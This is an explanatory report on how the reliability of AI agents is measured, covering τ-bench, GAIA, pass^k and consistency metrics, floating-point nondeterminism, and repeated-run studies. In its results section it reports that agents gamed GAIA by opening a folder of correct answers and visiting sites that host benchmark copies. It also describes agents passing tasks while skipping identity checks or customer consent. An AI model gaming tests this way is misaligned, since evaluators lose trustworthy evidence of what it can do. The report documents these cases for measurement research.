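# Consistency, accountability and responsiveness to feedback in AI agents, and how they are measured

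## What an AI agent is, and why a success rate does not show that it can be relied on

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools that have effects outside the conversation. For example, a system that looks up an airline booking, cancels it and starts the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the refund rules is not. People use agents to change software, manage databases, search the web and deal with customers, often without watching each step, so they need a reason to expect that the agent will do the job properly. The evidence they have is usually a success rate, which is the share of test tasks that the agent completed.

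The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold does the rest, giving the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's message and a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends or the scaffold reaches a step limit. The accumulating text serves as the agent's short-term memory, and some scaffolds also keep notes or files that outlast the session. A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of the actions in it.

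### A refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes the rules, tools and customer records of a fictional airline, in enough detail to trace a refund from the first message to the database. One sample record is for a business-class round trip between Dallas and Los Angeles. The customer booked it on 2 May 2024 for flights on 22 and 26 May, paid $4,986 with a gift card and bought no travel insurance. The current date in the simulation is 15 May.

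Suppose this customer writes that the trip is off and asks for a refund. The scaffold passes the message to the model together with the airline's policy. The policy requires the agent to have a user number, a reservation number and a reason before it cancels anything, so it should first ask the customer for these. Once the customer answers, the model calls a tool that returns the reservation record.

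Now the agent has to apply the rules. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight, but neither condition holds here. An economy customer could then cancel only with travel insurance, and only for health or weather reasons. Business-class customers may always cancel, as long as they have not yet flown any part of the trip. The agent must then describe what it is about to do and get an explicit yes before it calls the cancellation tool, which is the one step in the run that changes anything. It then tells the customer to expect the refund on the gift card in five to seven business days.

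The software enforces very little of this sequence. The tools enforce some restrictions, for example by returning an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules, and the policy warns the agent of this. If the customer had held an uninsured economy ticket, the same call would still have gone through and the airline would have paid out money it did not owe, though the conversation could have looked the same to the customer.

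### How researchers test agents and grade the runs

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench from requests of this kind, 50 for the airline and 115 for an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want. In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both sums. The researchers wrote each instruction so that the policy permits exactly one outcome. To find ambiguities, they ran a model on every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed.

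Automatic grading is possible because only one outcome is permitted. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The run passes only if both checks succeed. The agent is free to choose its wording and what it looks up along the way.

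*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, because the agent has to browse the web, open files or combine several sources. One of the easier questions is how many patients were enrolled in a particular 2018 acne trial, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). The questions fall into three levels, from those that need at most one tool and about five steps to those that may need any number of steps. Every question has one short answer, and a program accepts a response only if it matches almost exactly. When the benchmark appeared, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. The agent never has to post, upload or book anything, so a failed run produces a wrong answer but does not alter any records.

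A score on either benchmark measures a whole configuration, not just the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 57.6% on GAIA's public questions in one scaffold, at a cost of $1,686. In another scaffold, with a higher reasoning setting, the same model reached 64.8% for $666. Because the scaffold and the reasoning setting both changed, the figures do not isolate the effect of the scaffold, but neither is the score of Claude Opus 4 alone. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole deployed system as the thing being tested, made up of the model, prompts, tools, guardrails and human oversight.

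Grading by final state is fast and objective, but it does not check how the agent reached that state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit yes, which breaks the shop's policy. A pass also does not show that the agent used the policy at all. When they removed the policy text from the instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, so most of its passes there apparently came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. These are 2024 models, but a better model would not remove the weakness, because it lies in the measure.

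The usual remedy is to have a language model act as judge, reading the trajectory and marking it against written criteria. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, used such a judge to look for four kinds of violation in τ-bench runs, including wrong amounts and missing identity checks. The paper describes an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a reference number. A judge that reads the whole trajectory could catch this fault, which a comparison of databases would miss. The judge can also be wrong, and the paper lists this among the limits of its safety results. Mialon and colleagues had avoided judges altogether. They argued that a judge has to be stronger than the model it marks, which rules out marking the strongest models, and that judges have subtle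 biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Newer benchmarks keep the general design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor in which the simulated customer can also call tools, as happens in technical support. *T1-Bench* (2026) combines a simulated customer, tools and policies across several service domains.

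### What the average leaves out

Even if grading is perfect, two agents that each succeed on 60% of their runs can differ in how far they can be relied on. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that receives the same request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. Another agent might handle six of ten kinds of request correctly every time and fail on the other four every time. An airline could use the second agent by sending those four kinds of request to its staff. It could not do this with the first agent, which may give opposite answers to two customers in identical circumstances. Benchmarks that run each task once cannot distinguish the two agents. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out an extra source of variation on GAIA, where agents work from live web results, so the same question can come out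 right on one run and wrong on the next.

The average also gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is. Two file-management agents could both succeed 80% of the time, but if one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder and the other occasionally deletes a shared drive's contents permanently, anyone would choose the first.

A success rate also doesn't show whether a person can predict which tasks an agent will fail. If the agent reports low confidence on the tasks it is about to get wrong, a person can check those and accept the rest. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task doesn't help anyone choose which ones to check, even if its success rate is exactly 70%.

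Reliability matters more when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate a coding assistant that is wrong one time in ten. The same error rate is more serious in a refund agent whose payments go out without review.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and has no failures to foresee, but they deny that this helps when the success rate is below 100%. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unreliability stops mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% success. They offer this range as a judgement and do not derive it. Still, the arithmetic supports them when volumes are large. An agent that handles a million requests at 99% success gets ten thousand of them wrong, and the airline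 still has to know which ones and how badly.

### How other engineers treat reliability

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars do not base a safety case on average performance. Reliability, in the classical definition that Rabanser and colleagues take from software and systems engineering, is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a given time under given conditions. That probability means little until someone has specified what counts as a failure, how the system will be used and under which conditions the reliability claim holds.

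The same study surveys how particular industries put this into practice. Aviation authorities grade hazards from minor to catastrophic and require the most severe to be the rarest, with a target for catastrophic failures below one in a billion per flight hour. Nuclear plants need safety systems that respond the same way every time within tight margins, and their analysts model how the plant could fail, how likely each path is and what would follow. Car makers have a standard for cases in which every component works as designed but the vehicle still does something unsafe, for instance because a sensor has reached its limits. Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns recurring across these fields: repeatable behaviour, tolerance of disturbance, foreseeable failure and bounded harm.

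The classical definition is harder to apply to agents, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and it can reach a correct result by an unsafe route. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their measures as a working substitute until the field agrees on the missing definitions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a stricter standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools the claim covers) and documented evidence, and they warn that the evidence may no longer apply once someone changes the model, a prompt or a tool. That standard looks out of reach at present for a general assistant, but it seems feasible for the refund agent, since an airline can list the requests the agent may handle and the outcomes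 that would count as failures.

### Consistency, accountability and responsiveness to feedback

Published frameworks divide reliability differently. The Princeton framework groups twelve metrics under four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to those four. Qi and colleagues treat reliability as one of five parts of trustworthiness, and place trajectories that an auditor can trace under another, "operational integrity".

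The Princeton study excludes accountability from its scope, along with fairness, transparency and privacy. None of its twelve metrics measures how an agent behaves after a person corrects it. But people who rely on an agent need accountability and responsiveness to feedback as well as consistent behaviour. This report uses the following working definitions of these three properties.

Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are across repeated runs of the same task.

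An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The question is who answers for it if something goes wrong, and whether anyone can establish what happened. The actor need not be the AI agent. Pan and colleagues hold that nobody should treat an agent as the accountable control, and in the refund case the obvious candidate is the airline.

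An agent is responsive to feedback if it changes its behaviour when the feedback is right, retains that change, and keeps its behaviour the same when the feedback is wrong. If a supervisor points out that the agent has misread the insurance rule, the agent should apply the rule properly from then on. If a customer insists that gold members may cancel any ticket, the agent should keep following the airline's policy, under which membership makes no difference to cancellation.

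## How consistency between runs is defined and calculated

To measure consistency, a tester gives an agent the same task several times and compares the runs. Runs can be consistent without being correct. For example, an airline agent that refuses every refund request is perfectly consistent, even though it is wrong to refuse customers who qualify.

Consistency is also a weaker property than determinism. A program is deterministic if the same input always produces exactly the same output. A refund agent that words its confirmation differently each time is still consistent in what matters to the airline if it always cancels the right booking and refunds the right sum. A deterministic model does not make a whole test repeatable, either. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used the least random setting for the agent's model but let the model playing the customer vary its wording, so two runs of the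 same task could produce different conversations.

Robustness is how well an agent keeps performing when the task stays the same but something around it changes. Repeating "cancel my subscription" word for word tests consistency, while replacing it with "end my plan" tests robustness. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. This ratio doesn't show whether the agent solves the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 6 out of ten in the original wording and tasks 5 to 10 after a rewording. Its success rate is 60% both times, so the ratio is 1, although the rewording changed the result on eight of the ten tasks.

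### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures start from p, the probability that an agent solves a given task in a single run. If the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The first formula, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, gives the probability that all of them do. For either metric, the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can test five candidate patches and keep one that works. If an airline's agent will handle the same request from many customers, pass^k is more relevant because each customer gets one attempt.

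Testers have to estimate these quantities, since nobody knows p. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k in 2024, run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, take a refund request that an agent handles correctly in three runs out of five. Five runs form ten pairs. In three of these pairs both runs succeed, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Nine of the pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would have given 0.36 for pass^2. That is too high on average, because squaring in effect also pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself.

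In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had solved exactly the same tasks in every run, and about 2% if it had a 61% chance of solving each task in each run. So GPT-4o solved many of the tasks only some of the time.

### Outcome consistency

An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, even if its runs are all alike, so pass^k measures capability and consistency together. To measure consistency separately, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate p on each task, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum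 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

The predictable and erratic agents described earlier show how the measures differ. Out of ten tasks, the predictable agent A always solves the same six, and the erratic agent B solves each task with probability 0.6.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
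| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Outcome consistency expected from five runs per task | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Someone who looked only at pass@5 would prefer B, whereas pass^5 and outcome consistency both favour A.

The last row of the table shows a bias in the usual calculation. A tester only has the observed success rate, and in a handful of runs an erratic agent will sometimes get the same result every time by luck. With K runs per task, the expected score is

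(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For agent B and five runs, this is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value. With one run per task, every agent would score a perfect 1. More runs shrink the bias. The tester can also remove it by subtracting the measured score from 1, multiplying the result by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task, and subtracting that from 1. A measured score of 0.60 from five runs per task becomes 0.50.

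Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and say their formula uses the biased sample variance, so their outcome scores overstate the consistency of erratic agents more than that of stable ones. They also acknowledge a mistake in the outcome calculation of an earlier preprint, which is a reason to take figures from the final version.

Outcome consistency, too, depends partly on capability. An agent with a 0.6 probability of solving each task scores 0.04, while one with a 0.99 probability scores 0.96.

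Outcome consistency can be perfect even when an agent fails in a different way each time. For example, an airline's agent might refuse a valid refund on one run, refund the wrong amount on the next, and cancel someone else's booking on a third. All three runs fail, so p is 0 and outcome consistency is 1. A tester can detect the differences by comparing the final state of the database between runs, in addition to checking whether each run passed.

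### Trajectory consistency

Two runs can reach the same outcome through different sequences of actions, or trajectories. The difference matters to an auditor who has to check that the agent followed a procedure, or to an engineer who has to undo its changes. Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories by the mix of actions and by their order.

For the mix, they count how often each type of action occurs in a run and turn the counts into shares. If one run has shares P, another has shares Q, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

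JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

with the sums taken over all action types. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

They compare the order using the edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. They divide this distance by the length of the longer sequence, average the results, and again subtract the average from 1.

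Suppose that in one run a refund agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking and cancels it. In a second run, it looks up the booking before the customer. The mix of actions is the same, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the order score is 0.33. A third run skips the customer lookup. Compared with the first run, it scores about 0.81 for mix and 0.67 for order.

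Rabanser and colleagues average the two scores. The harmless swap averages 0.67 and the missing customer check 0.74, so the run that left out the check counts as more similar to the original. The measures give every action equal weight, so a tester who cares about particular steps has to look for those steps directly.

The measures also depend on what the tester records as an action. If the record contains only tool names, a refund of $50 and a refund of $500 count as the same action. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case of this problem. In two trajectories, an agent called the same tool to get personality scores for the same list of characteristics, but it filled in an optional "scale" setting in only one of them. The records contained only the function's name, so the two trajectories looked identical.

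Some tasks have several good solutions, so a low trajectory score is not necessarily a fault. For example, a programmer could fix a bug in either of two modules, and an agent that alternates between them may carry out both fixes well. Raj and colleagues propose grouping similar trajectories and then measuring consistency within each group, to distinguish choosing between strategies from executing them erratically. When they tried this, they concluded that the records first needed more detail, such as the content of each command. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where variety is useful, such as in creative work.

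Pan and colleagues would also compare the agent's written reasoning across runs, checking whether its key intermediate claims agree. This could reveal an agent that approves the same refund in two runs but gives contradictory reasons.

### Resource consistency

An agent that reaches the same result every time can still be hard to budget for. Resource consistency measures how much its costs vary, using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the CV for each type of resource, such as money, time or the number of calls, and combine them as

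resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

The score is 1 if the costs never vary and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

In the paper's example, a data-analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. For these two runs alone, the CV is about 0.96 for tokens and 0.88 for tool calls, which gives a resource consistency of about 0.40. Because a fiftyfold difference in tokens still leaves the score well above zero, a middling score may hide a very large difference in cost. For budgeting, the range of costs is easier to interpret.

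Rabanser and colleagues calculate cost consistency from successful runs only, so that an agent that sometimes gives up early does not appear to have erratic costs. But an agent may finish in five steps whenever it succeeds and repeat the same search until it reaches the step limit whenever it fails. It would score high because its successful runs cost about the same, even though the customer also pays for the failed ones. If only one of five runs succeeds, variation cannot be calculated.

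Time is a doubtful measure of the agent's own behaviour, since a busy server can delay two identical runs by different amounts.

### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, gives an explanation.

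Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each operation. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of addition can therefore change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. When Horace He added the same eight numbers in random orders, he got 102 different totals.

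"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" shows that a graphics processor normally adds numbers in a fixed order when a language model generates text. A processor that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit. This contradicts the common theory that the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time.

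The variation comes from other people's requests, which the server processes together with the user's as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself, but when it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and add up the partial results. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control. The same prompt can therefore be calculated slightly differently at different times, even though the server would give identical answers to an identical set of requests.

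These rounding differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. Agents are especially sensitive to this because a different word in a search query can bring back different results, which then affect every later step.

Software can prevent this by using the same order of addition for every batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical prompts at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, but with a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 completions were the same. The fix slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem, and describes how the fix was added to SGLang, an open-source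 program for running language models. Customers who use a model through a company's servers depend on that company to apply the fix.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that the variation they measured would come from causes such as batching. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, do not let users set the temperature, so these models ran on their default settings. Some of the difference in consistency between models may therefore come from their temperature settings. Rabanser and colleagues add that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

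Full determinism would also make a repeated-run test almost meaningless. If a model always produced the same text from the same input and the environment never changed, the agent would score a perfect 1 on every consistency measure after any number of runs, even if adding one comma to a customer's request could reverse its decision.

### Comparing runs when the wording changes

Raj and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing runs on different versions of a task that should mean the same thing. They call the result consistency, though under this report's definitions it combines consistency with robustness.

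For final outputs they start with a similarity function, known as a kernel, that gives any two outputs a score between 0 and 1. It could check for an exact match, measure similarity of meaning or use the verdict of another language model. The consistency of a task is the average similarity over all distinct pairs of its outputs:

U = the sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs

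Statisticians call this type of average a U-statistic. If the outputs are independent draws from one distribution, U is an unbiased estimate of the expected similarity between two new outputs.

In their experiments, Raj and colleagues score a pair of runs as 1 if both pass or both fail, and as 0 otherwise. Two runs of agent B agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for repeated runs of one task no agent's true score can be below 0.5. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, agent B scores 0.04. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives outcome consistency, so figures from the two papers must be converted to the same scale before they are compared. The pairwise version has the advantage that it never compares a run with itself, so a small number of runs does not inflate an erratic agent's score.

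Raj and colleagues also offer a significance test of whether consistency is perfect. The test has limited use because perfect consistency requires every pair to agree, so a single disagreement disproves it. There is also no variance for the test to use when consistency is perfect. A significant result establishes only that the agent sometimes varies, and the size of U shows how much.

For trajectories they use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The tester runs the original task at least twice and the reworded task at least twice, then calculates

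MMD² = (average similarity among the original runs) + (average similarity among the reworded runs) − 2 × (average similarity between an original and a reworded run)

Suppose the original runs have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, and so do the reworded runs. If the average similarity between original and reworded runs is also 0.8, MMD² is 0 and the rewording made no measurable difference. If it is only 0.6, MMD² is 0.4. An agent whose trajectories vary widely can therefore have an MMD of zero, provided they vary in the same way under both wordings. MMD measures only what the rewording changed beyond this run-to-run variation, which the repeated-run measures capture.

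The kernel must meet a mathematical condition called positive definiteness, which a kernel built directly from edit distance may not meet. Raj and colleagues use the global alignment kernel instead. Edit distance uses only the way of matching two sequences that needs the fewest edits, whereas this kernel sums over every way of matching them and gives more weight to those that need fewer edits. As that weighting becomes more extreme, the result approaches ordinary edit distance.

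#### The experiment and its results

Raj and colleagues tested two agents on 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 64 data-transformation tasks from Spider2-DBT and 500 tool-calling tasks from BFCL. One agent used OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini with the Codex scaffold, and the other used Kimi-K2 with the OpenHands scaffold. They ran each version of each task three times.

Some changes affected only the instructions. The researchers had a model paraphrase them, translated them into another language and back, or inserted typos and irrelevant text. Other changes affected the environment. In the software bug tasks, the agent had to fetch the problem description from a simulated issue tracker. In the data tasks, the researchers reordered the columns or translated their headings, and in the tool-calling tasks they changed the required format from JSON to XML, two common data formats.

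Changes to the instructions did limited damage, and agreement between runs mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.90. Changes to the environment could do much more. With the issue tracker, the OpenHands agent's accuracy on software bugs was 25%, with a stated margin of more than 16 points either way, and its agreement score was 0.605. It used nearly the same mix of actions (0.931) but in a different order (0.549). The Codex agent showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.970 for mix and 0.584 for order.

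The change to XML was worse, cutting the OpenHands agent's accuracy to 0.1% and its agreement score to 0.345. Random variation alone cannot push the true agreement rate below one half, so a score this low means the new format broke tasks the agent could otherwise do. Raj and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, while the same calls worked in JSON. The finding is about one model's handling of one format, and an engineer could avoid the problem by keeping to JSON.

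On the data tasks, both agents had low accuracy and reasonably stable results, which Raj and colleagues read as consistent failure. The agents differed when edit distance was modified to give later actions more weight. When the column order changed, the Codex agent's trajectories diverged mostly near the start, about 22% of the way through, and the weighting raised its order score from 0.646 to 0.711. The OpenHands agent's trajectories diverged around the middle, and its score fell from 0.431 to 0.377. Early differences are often harmless because the agent is still gathering information, but later ones are more worrying because it may already be writing its results. Raj and colleagues therefore recommend steadier initial planning for coding agents and checks near the end for data agents.

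They also varied the strength of some changes on 50 of the software tasks. Accuracy declined gradually as they paraphrased the instructions three, six and ten times in succession. It showed no such trend as they added more unused code to the project. The agent did better with a medium amount than with a little, which suggests that it ignored the extra code.

The method works only if the changed task is still equivalent to the original, which is not always true. In one of the paper's examples, random typing errors altered the exact text that a corrected function was supposed to return, so an agent that followed the altered instructions faithfully would fail the test. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase or translation can also shift the meaning, and that they have no general way to check for this. A tester should read a sample of the changed tasks before treating a low score as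 a fault in the agent.

### How many runs are enough

Testers with a limited number of runs must choose how many tasks to include and how many times to run each one. Raj and colleagues suggest making the two numbers roughly equal when the tester knows nothing in advance, so 400 runs would be split into 20 tasks with 20 runs each. This assumes that the agent is about equally consistent on every task. If its consistency varies between tasks, much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, and only adding more tasks will reduce that uncertainty.

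Pan and colleagues warn that the ranking of agents can also change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the judge and the running time. An agent may rank first because the sampled tasks suit it. They recommend variance-component analysis, which divides the variation in scores into the parts due to the agent, the task and the combination of the two. If most of the variation comes from the combination, the test cannot show that one agent is better in general.

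Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs of each task, and exactly k runs give only a coarse estimate. With five runs, each task counts as either 1 or 0 in the estimate of pass^5. Agent B has a true pass^5 of about 0.08, but in a test of ten tasks with five runs each, it has a 45% chance of scoring zero because it completes no task in all five runs.

Rarer failures take more runs to find. An agent that fails in 1% of its runs will complete five runs without a failure 95% of the time, so five successes hardly distinguish it from an agent that never fails. A tester needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 3,000 if the agent fails once in a thousand runs.

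## What repeated tests of agents have found

Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve reliability metrics to 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy improved a lot. The underlying scores, published on the team's dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), rose a lot for some properties and hardly at all for others.

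### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times under normal conditions.

The researchers then measured robustness by changing one thing at a time. In the first test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One rewrite of a question about the population of a capital city ended in "latest census pls". In the second test, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, mostly through simulated timeouts, server errors and rate limits. In the third, the researchers changed the format of the tools and data, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

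After each task, the researchers showed the agent its full history and asked it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for rule violations.

The final version of the study fixes two problems in the preprint. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave an agent 0 for a task it solved in four runs out of five, while the final version's formula gives it 0.36. The second problem was cheating on GAIA. According to the dashboard, agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and they often went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers and blocked the common sites. Looking up answers makes an agent appear both accurate and consistent. In a similar case, one scaffold's results were withdrawn from the same university's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* because the scaffold's worked examples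 included test tasks.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models. On the dashboard, the averages over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87, where 1 means repeated runs of a task always had the same result.

The τ-bench scores seem to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's τ-bench page gives a success rate of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that percentage. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs per task, and means it got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. It therefore solved 23 or 24 tasks at least once, but failed about one in five of those at least once, leaving 18 or 19 that it solved in every run.

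Progress is hard to see with so few tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.761 corresponds to mixed results on seven tasks, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 corresponds to six, compared with five for GPT-5.5. Over two years, the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five, while the success rate rose from 20.5% to 79.5%.

This comparison is unfair to the newer model, because Claude 3 Haiku is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. The problem is clearer on GAIA, where Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, but Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2%.

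Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. That may be true, but the formula also favours weak models. An agent with a 12.9% chance of solving each task would have a true outcome consistency of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for an agent with a 79.2% chance. Of the 15 agents, the one with the lowest outcome consistency score has a success rate of about 50%, and the four most accurate have the four highest scores.

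A more accurate agent is not always more consistent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model 13 months older (62.8% compared with 52.5%), but its outcome consistency is lower (0.60 compared with 0.73).

All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order of those actions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. The two scores use different scales, so the size of the gap means little. Changes in order can also be harmless.

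Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because searching the web is more open-ended than using an airline's tools. GPT-5.2 had the lowest resource consistency on GAIA, at 0.54, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 62% of the average cost. Costs were also less predictable on the harder questions, where the Gemini and Claude models took many more actions.

Outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily with question difficulty, rather than being lowest on medium-difficulty questions, which an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Some agents were most consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they reliably failed them.

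Raj and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, provide an independent comparison from 2026. When they changed only the instructions, two runs of a task mostly agreed between 75% and 90% of the time, which is 0.50 to 0.80 on the Princeton scale. After correction for the bias from using only three runs, GPT-5.2 scores 0.69 on τ-bench and GPT-5.5 0.74, both within that range. The match is only rough, because the tasks and models differ and Raj and colleagues' figures include the effect of rewording. But in both studies, agents often got a different result when they repeated a task.

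### Robustness to faults, new formats and rewording

Most agents lost almost no accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but some had much more trouble when requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an agent can cope with a technical failure but not with a casually worded request.

However, the test of tool faults was mild. In the paper's code outline, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. Since 20% of calls start with a fault, the agent receives an error in about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would receive no errors in about four runs out of five. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can recover from broken tools. GPT-5.2 is an exception to the high scores.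 Its fault score on GAIA was 0.62, a surprisingly large drop for so few errors.

Scores for rewording on GAIA range from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, meaning it lost 27% of its successes when the researchers changed the wording. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. Most of the newer models handled rewording well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the short list of tools in τ-bench's airline tasks limits the damage from a misunderstanding, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.

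Some of the loss may come from the rewrites. The paper describes a filter that removed stray formatting and discarded rewrites shorter than ten characters, but no check that each rewrite kept the original question's meaning. If GPT-4o dropped a detail from a question, an agent could fail even if it understood the rewritten question.

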